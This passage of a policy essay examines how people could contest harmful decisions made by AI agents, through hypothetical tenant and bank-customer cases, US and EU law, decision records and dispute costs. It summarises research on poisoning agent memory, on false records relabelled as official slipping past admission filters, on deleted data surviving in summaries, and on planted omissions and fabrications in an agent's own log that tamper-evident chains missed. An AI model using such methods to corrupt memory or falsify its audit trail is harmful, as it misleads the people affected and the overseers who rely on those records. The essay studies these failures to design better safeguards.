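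The landlord would have to run Lena's application many times with the eviction and many times without it. Suppose she reached the top five in 2 of 20 runs with it and 9 of 20 without. The error then lowered her chance of having the landlord read her application from about 45% to 10%. Courts have valued lost chances before. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), the English Court of Appeal upheld £100 in damages for a woman who had missed the last stage of a contest, in which 50 finalists competed for 12 prizes. However, she had a contract with the organiser and Lena had none with the landlord, so the case doesn't establish that Lena could claim damages.

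### A person who is told

Under the FTC's guidance, the landlord must notify Lena even if the report played only a small part in the decision, and he may do so by telephone. But he may not know that his agent bought a report, and he never looked at the applicants ranked below fifth. Many courts would not let her sue him for failing to notify her.

It is less clear whether the two later landlords also owe her a notice. Their agents relied on a note from a shared memory, so the landlords owe one if the software company is a consumer reporting agency. The company comes close to the statutory definition because it gathers information about tenants and supplies it to landlords for a fee. It would reply that it only stores its customers' notes, much as Eightfold says it works with its customers' own data.

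Under the GDPR, people are entitled to notice even if they haven't been refused anything. An organisation that obtains someone's data from another source must generally tell that person within a month, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. If Lena lived in Europe, she should therefore hear from the landlord, the screening firm and the software company, if each one obeys the rule.

### Time to investigate before the harm is done

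A screening firm has 30 days to investigate a dispute, but the flat Lena applied for was taken in two days. Tenants do not get the early notice that job applicants get. This gap predates AI agents, because landlords were already filling flats quickly.

Agents widen it in two ways. They leave no time for a person to object. Lena's application was ranked 41st within four minutes of arriving. They also spread the error while it is being investigated. Even if she had filed a dispute on the Thursday, the FCRA would have let the firm keep reporting the judgment until it finished investigating, and the other two landlords' agents read the note within that month. There is also no equivalent of a bank's provisional credit, because a landlord can't lend Lena a flat that someone else has moved into.

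### A correction that reaches every copy

Suppose Lena finds out and the screening firm deletes the judgment. At her request, it must tell the landlord, who received the report within the past six months. Under the GDPR's broader rule, an organisation must pass a correction on to everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Both rules depend on a list of recipients. Neither helps much with a note that an agent wrote in its own words and other agents have since reworded.

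Errors in an agent's memory tend to last. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted 133 plausible wrong facts in an assistant's memory of long conversations, and 80% were still there at the end. The assistant then answered 45% of the related questions wrongly, compared with 2% when the researchers had only reordered the sentences in its memory. In 97% of the wrong answers, it quoted the planted record as evidence. The damage was much smaller when another record still held the right fact.

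Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, found the same pattern among agents that share a memory. When the memory held one false statement and nothing to contradict it, an agent with no other source repeated it in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. When a true statement was stored beside it, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of tests and both answers in another 29%. The later landlords' agents also have nothing to contradict what they read, because nobody has written Lena's side into the memory.

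Li and colleagues also tested filters that decide what may enter the memory. The best one, which accepted only statements from authoritative sources, blocked false copies labelled as web text. But when a reworded copy was labelled as coming from an official register, agents repeated it in 70% of tests. Lena's eviction note would pass such a filter because the judgment is a genuine court record about a different woman.

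Deleting the note may not be enough, because software that gives agents a long-term memory has a model write new memories from old ones (*Forget the Lineage*, 2026). In one test, 2,795 conversation turns produced 967 such memories. Backups and search indexes hold more copies, and one version of the memory tool mem0 wrote the text of each deleted memory into a history table. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that deletion usually changes one copy and leaves the summaries made from it.

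*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deleted information could be recovered from a summary. The researchers stored a secret code in a small model's memory, let the system write a summary, and deleted the original record. One direct question still recovered the code in about two-thirds of cases. The summary kept the deleted text by design, so the figure doesn't show how often commercial products fail this way. When the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that had drawn on the record, recovery fell to zero, but they had a complete account of which summaries those were. The log in Li and colleagues' system recorded which statements an agent had read but not which one it was restating.

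Later evidence doesn't reliably fix a bad note either. An agent might read a reference showing that Lena rented in another city throughout 2023, which implies that the eviction wasn't hers. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a new fact undermines an old memory without mentioning it, as when someone who cycles to work breaks a leg. The best of the early-2026 models it tested scored 55%. An agent can also repeat an error it has already corrected. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent that corrected a false memory of which room it was in and later got the room wrong again.

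It may be better to mark an error than to erase it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that agents recovered from a mistake in 66% of cases when a truthful note accompanied it, and in 51% when the note was neutral. Rewriting the history as if the agent had acted correctly made recovery slightly less likely than leaving it unchanged. The same may hold for Lena, because if the software company silently removes her note, the next agent can search the court records and make the same match again.

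Two American rules come close to helping. According to the FTC's guidance, a landlord who has finished with a report must securely dispose of it and any information he gathered from it, so his agent should not have kept the note. The second rule requires an agency that interviews people about someone's character to verify adverse information again before reusing it in a later report if the information is more than three months old. This rule exempts public records, so it would not have stopped anyone from reusing the judgment.

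### Fraud and money-laundering flags

A bank's agent can flag a customer who, unlike Lena, hasn't applied for anything, and the law may forbid the bank from telling him about the flag.

Suppose Omar runs a market stall and deposits cash every week. His bank's AI agent flags the pattern as possible money laundering, an employee agrees, and the bank reports him to the authorities. US, UK and EU law bar the bank from telling him about the report. In the UK, an employee who tells him commits the crime of tipping off if the disclosure is likely to harm an investigation.

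The secrecy has good reasons. A launderer who learned of the report could move the money, destroy records or work out which patterns to avoid. Secrecy also protects the employees who make reports. Banks have to report suspicions without waiting for proof, so they will inevitably report many innocent people. A report does Omar little harm if only investigators read it, but it can hurt him badly if the bank also freezes his money or closes his account.

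Banks can often say more than they do. US rules keep secret the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying transactions, so the bank can ask Omar where the cash comes from and look at his invoices. Companies have no general duty to keep ordinary fraud flags secret. UK data protection law lets a company withhold information about these flags only as far as disclosure would be likely to harm the prevention or detection of crime. In the Dutch regulator's view, suspected fraud did not excuse Uber from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, although the AI Act and Colorado's law both make exceptions for fraud detection.

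A wrongly flagged customer can do several things now:

- He can ask the bank what documents it needs. This sometimes resolves the matter without anyone mentioning a report.
- In the UK, he can complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can examine evidence that the bank may not show him.
- If a UK bank has recorded him with Cifas, which runs a shared fraud database, he can request his entry and challenge it.
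- If a US bank closes his account and reports this to ChexSystems, a consumer reporting agency for bank accounts, he has the FCRA's rights to see and dispute the record.

Lawsuits seldom succeed. Jayesh Shah sued HSBC in London over delayed transfers, which he said had cost him more than $300 million. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the bank had to prove it had suspected money laundering. In 2012 the High Court found that the bank had suspected it and dismissed his claim. In the United States, a federal statute protects banks from liability for reporting such suspicions.

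AI agents make secrecy riskier for the customer. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents almost always repeated statements that nobody had contested. A suspicion stored in a memory that the bank's other agents read is that kind of statement, and Omar can't contest it because it is kept secret from him. The bank must also decide whether its customer-service agent can read the alert. If it can, it might reveal the alert to Omar, but otherwise it can't tell him why his payment is late.

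### Why agents might be easier to challenge than people

AI agents could well make disputes easier. An agent can log every search, page and message, with times, whereas a landlord who throws away an application leaves no record of his reasons. Chen and colleagues found that complete logs raised the share of correctly identified steps from 17% to 30%, and that letting the tool rerun parts of the task raised it further, to 33%.

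A reviewer can also run an agent a hundred times on corrected facts. Nobody can do that with a clerk, who remembers the first decision and may want to defend it. A company that needs repeatable scores can choose a model that produces them, as Ul Haq and colleagues' table shows.

These advantages depend on what the company keeps and who may see it. To rerun Lena's application, the landlord would need the saved web pages, the screening report and the same version of the model, which its developer may have withdrawn. A full log can also mislead its readers. In two-thirds of the cases where Jiang and colleagues had planted a wrong fact, the model that checked its own memory found nothing wrong, because the record it had cited supported its answer. The log of Lena's case would look just as sound, because it would cite a real judgment against another person named Lena Ortiz. Her date of birth would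 expose the error, and she could supply it in a minute if anyone told her about the judgment.

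## What would a workable right against agent decisions contain?

Under a workable right, people would learn when an AI agent has harmed them, the evidence would be preserved, and an independent person would check the decision while a correction could still help. Nearly every part of this exists in some law or proposal, but no law in force combines them all. If people dispute 1% of decisions, reviewing the disputes might cost a company about 25 cents per decision, though agents that file disputes in bulk could multiply that cost. The procedure would still do little for people who never dispute anything.

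### Notice and a responsible organisation

Lena Ortiz lost her chance at a flat without anyone formally refusing her. A duty to notify should therefore depend on how the person is affected, whether or not anyone records a refusal. The National Consumer Law Center has proposed part of this by asking Congress to require notices that explain major decisions about housing and financial services, even when the decision-maker used no consumer report.

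According to Shi and DiFranzo, a person who never chose to use the agent needs to know what it did that involved her, what authority it claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. She also needs a reference number to identify the action she is disputing.

Software that ranks 60 applicants can easily email them notices too, but people ignore notices if they get too many. Lawmakers could require notices only in areas such as housing, work and credit, and only for serious effects such as a frozen payment or a ranking so low that no human read the application.

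The deployer should be the responsible organisation. In Lena's case, that is the landlord. She would send him one dispute, and he would pass it to the screening firm and the software company. This is hard on a landlord who has only one flat to let and could not have seen the mistake. He would need contracts that let him recover the cost from his suppliers.

### The decision record

A reviewer can check only the records that the deployer has kept. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a chain of records from the source data to the effects of the decision, including a record of each time one agent hands work to another.

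*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) lists seven things that an agent's audit log must contain. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft. The list mainly covers whether an agent had permission to act, so it omits much of what Lena would need.

| What a decision record should hold | What it makes possible | What the IETF draft requires |
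|---|---|---|
| Reference number, time and affected person | Finding the decision | The number and time |
| Responsible organisation | Knowing whom to ask | Nothing |
| Agent, model version and settings | Running the decision again | The agent's identity |
| Instructions and rules in force | Checking that the agent applied the right rule | Nothing |
| A copy of each source, and the details that linked it to the person | Spotting someone else's eviction | What the agent accessed, but not what it found |
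| The output and the reasons given | Knowing what to challenge | The action requested |
| What any human saw and did | Judging whether the review was genuine | Whether the action had authorisation |
| Everyone who received the result | Passing on a correction | Nothing |

At one megabyte per decision, the records of ten million decisions would take up ten terabytes, which costs a few hundred dollars a month to store at typical cloud prices. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the records would contain details of every applicant's debts, illnesses and family. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each reader a limited view of the same record. For example, Lena would see the sources about her, and an auditor would see the rules and the model version. The deployer should delete the record once the deadline for disputes has passed.

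### Whether the record is complete

A company could leave things out of its own log. Kasselman and colleagues require logs to be tamper-evident. One way is to include in each entry a code computed from the previous entry, so that later changes can be detected. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains that this protects existing entries but can't reveal that an entry was never written. Zhao cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log an agent's software kept about itself. A chain of codes over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

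The solution is a second record kept by someone else. For example, the screening firm's records would show that the landlord's agent bought a report on Lena even if the agent's log did not. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt and publish it in encrypted form. But only the agent's owner could decrypt the receipts, so Lena would need the landlord's cooperation or a court order. An agent that ranked her without calling any outside service would leave no receipt. Figuera also accepts that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

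Other proposals from 2026 deal with related problems:

- *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) would store proof of agents' messages and human approvals on a blockchain, and keep sensitive content elsewhere.
- IETF's *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026) would tie an agent's action to the exact request that received authorisation. This could help Ruth prove that she had approved one lamp.
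- Payment companies are working on agent identity. American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table* reports that Visa's system lets shops verify that an agent is legitimate, and that Mastercard's ties each agent to a cardholder. Neither shows whether the agent did what its user wanted.

Zhao treats a claim as undecidable if the record needed to settle it is missing, and leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. In a dispute, the company should bear it, because only the company could have kept the record. Credit reporting law already works this way, requiring bureaus to delete whatever they cannot verify.

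### Reasons, reruns and review

Before sending the notice, a deployer can test its reasons by changing the facts the notice names and rerunning the decision several times.

The same method can show whether an error affected the decision. If a run costs 10 cents, 20 runs with the eviction and 20 without it cost $4. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if correcting the facts would change the decision, a company that follows its own standards has to reverse the original one.

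The reviewer should not take direction from whoever made the decision, and should see evidence the agent did not select. Abiri adds that reviewers need access to the record and that companies should publish their time limits. Shi and DiFranzo found that only four of the 63 documents they examined clearly described an independent check. They point out that a second AI model may repeat the first one's mistake if it works from the same material. Companies would therefore still need human reviewers, whose time is the procedure's main expense.

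### A pause or temporary remedy

Thornhill asked Colorado to protect people from avoidable harm during a review, but the appropriate protection depends on the decision. Banks already give customers provisional credit while they review a dispute. A landlord could wait a day before letting a flat, which would cost about $50 in lost rent at $1,500 a month.

The National Consumer Law Center suggests applying an existing law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, to frozen bank accounts. On this reading, if fraud software blocks an electronic withdrawal, the bank has in effect made "an incorrect transfer of zero", and the customer could use the Act's error procedure, with its deadlines. Banks seem to think the Act does not apply. Some customers report that their bank credited disputed money and froze it again within hours, so a temporary remedy needs a rule against cancelling it without new evidence.

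The banks' best reply is that a fraudster would use the pause to empty the account. The Center accepts that banks sometimes have to act quickly, but argues that they often suspect innocent people. It cites an industry study in which a sample of the largest banks filed more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity and heard back from law enforcement about a median of 4%. The lack of a response doesn't prove that a customer is innocent, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. A bank could release enough money for rent and food and keep the rest frozen until a reviewer decides.

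### Corrections, deadlines and penalties

When a reviewer finds an error, the deployer should send the correction to everyone who received the result, without waiting for the person to ask. The GDPR comes close to requiring this. Sending corrections is easy if the record lists the recipients, but much harder if someone has to trace reworded copies. Abiri also wants remedies to change faulty rules. The screening firm, for example, might have to stop matching court records by name alone.

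Thirty days may be an acceptable time to answer a dispute about a credit file, but someone applying for a flat needs a first answer within about a day. A company that misses the deadline could owe the person a fixed sum, like the $100 to $1,000 available under the FCRA for wilful violations. Lawmakers could also let the person win the dispute by default. That would sometimes delete a true record because a landlord was away and missed the deadline, so default wins might be better limited to temporary remedies.

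### What the procedure would do for Lena

Soon after the ranking, Lena would get a message naming the eviction judgment and the court it came from. She could reply the same evening with her date of birth. The reviewer would remove the judgment and have the agent rank her again. The new ranking may still leave her outside the top five, so the simplest remedy is for the landlord to read her application himself. The software company would mark its note as wrong and tell the two other landlords.

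He might still choose someone else, since the procedure gives her fair consideration and not the flat. It would also miss several kinds of harm:

- If she doesn't see the message for two days, the flat may be gone, and a payment for the lost chance would not house her.
- If the eviction is hers but followed a long stay in hospital, there is no error to correct. A reviewer could weigh her explanation but would not have to accept it.
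- If the agent ranks people from one neighbourhood lower, each file may look reasonable by itself. The pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants.
- If a bank has to keep its suspicion secret, as with Omar, the notice can't name the reason.

### What reviewing disputes would cost

Suppose a company's agents make ten million decisions a year, people dispute 1% of them, and each dispute takes 30 minutes to review. The 100,000 disputes would take 50,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 28 people at 1,800 hours each. At $50 an hour, the company would pay $2.5 million, or 25 cents per decision.

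Agents that file disputes on people's behalf could quickly increase the number of disputes. If the company refuses one person in five and every refused person's agent automatically files a dispute, the number of disputes rises to 20% of the number of decisions. If each agent files three times, it rises to 60%.

| Share of decisions disputed | Hours at 30 minutes each | Reviewers needed | Time per dispute if the company keeps 28 reviewers |
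|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 28 | 30 minutes |
| 5% | 250,000 | 139 | 6 minutes |
| 20% | 1 million | 556 | 90 seconds |
| 60% | 3 million | 1,667 | 30 seconds |

In the last row, reviewers would have about as long for each dispute as TransUnion's staff had for each item in 2021. Payment disputes may face similar pressure. Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* cites a forecast of 324 million chargebacks a year by 2028, not counting the effect of AI agents. Chargebacks911 sells dispute services, so it benefits when businesses worry about disputes.

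Software could settle many disputes cheaply, but credit bureaus' filters show the danger of letting software reject disputes. Software could be allowed to decide only in the person's favour, with everything else sent to a human. A second dispute over the same decision could require new evidence, which would stop an agent from filing the same complaint every month. Neither rule would prevent a large number of first disputes, some of which would be justified.

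### What consumer groups and businesses want

The National Consumer Law Center wants specific reasons for decisions in more areas, and a clear right to sue a company that fails to send a required notice. It rejects safe harbours, which shield companies from liability if they follow approved practices. It argues that good practices already protect a company because they lead to fewer violations.

Businesses can object that a small fault in a form letter sent to a million people could cost $100 million at $100 per person, even if nobody suffered a loss. A law could meet much of this objection by allowing private suits only for real losses and serious failures, and leaving minor faults in wording to regulators. A missing notice would have to count as a serious failure, because people who never hear of a decision can't use their other rights.

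Businesses also worry about trade secrets, but many disputes don't involve them. Lena needs to see the court record and how the firm matched it to her, and the firm can show her both without revealing its scoring formula. If a dispute depends on the formula, a court or regulator can examine it in private, as EU law provides.

Gaming is a problem in some cases but not in others. A borrower who learns that missed payments count against her may start to pay on time, which is what the lender wants, but a fraudster who learns which transfers set off an alert can avoid them. In fraud cases, an outside reviewer could examine evidence that the customer can't see, as the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service already does.

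Cost is the hardest objection to answer. One participant in the US bankers' symposium on AI payments suggested a dispute system modelled on the FCRA. That system may be too slow for agents that make payments continuously, and would be expensive without some limit on disputes.

### Audits, collective claims, liability and insurance

Some scholars think that individual rights burden the people least able to use them. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use explanations, and that regulators should put more weight on assessing systems before companies use them. Shi and DiFranzo similarly worry that a company using AI agents can publish detailed logs and still leave people who can't interpret them to prove and repair its errors. Evidence from Medicare Advantage supports the concern, since few patients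 appealed even though most of those who did appeal won.

A personal AI agent could do much of that work. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* proposes that AI products for personal finance should help people use their legal rights and not present a refusal as final. Such help would narrow the gap between people who know how to complain and people who don't, but it would also lead to more of the bulk disputes that businesses fear.

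Audits can find errors that nobody disputes, and they take little staff time. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen refusals at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours, a little over a quarter of one reviewer's year. If 13% of refusals were wrong, as in the US government's Medicare sample, the audit would estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. But an auditor could easily miss the error in Lena's file, because the file looks sound to anyone who doesn't have her date of birth.

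Collective claims work well when the same error affects many people, as it did in Robodebt. But the Robodebt claim did not settle until about six years after the scheme began, and people harmed by an agent that makes a different mistake in each case have less in common to sue over.

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its agent causes even if the company was careful. Lena would not have to prove which agent was at fault, which even researchers with full logs often can't establish. She would still have to learn of the error and show that it harmed her. Insurance could protect a small landlord from a large claim, and an insurer might charge him less if his agent checks dates of birth.

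Compensation works best when a loss has a clear price. According to Financial IT, American Express has committed to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents. That could repay Ruth for nine unwanted lamps without a long argument over whether the agent had authority to buy them, but Lena's lost chance at a home is hard to price. She needs an individual right because she knows the fact that shows the error. People who never dispute a decision depend on audits, which work better if the law requires the company to correct every error the auditor finds.

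### Laws and bills that adopt some of these parts

California has enacted a few of these protections for people who already have a job. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed the No Robo Bosses Act (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes the bill as it stood before he signed it. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output, and the employer must notify the worker and, if she asks, describe the data the system used. The law also bans retaliation against workers who use these rights. Its rules on discipline and dismissal would not help a rejected applicant.

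Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. He also wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their client's interests first. That duty would help Ruth more than Lena, because a landlord's agent would owe its loyalty to the landlord. In October, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

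From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to be able to record events automatically. Zhao notes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could comply and still lack the record a rejected applicant needs.
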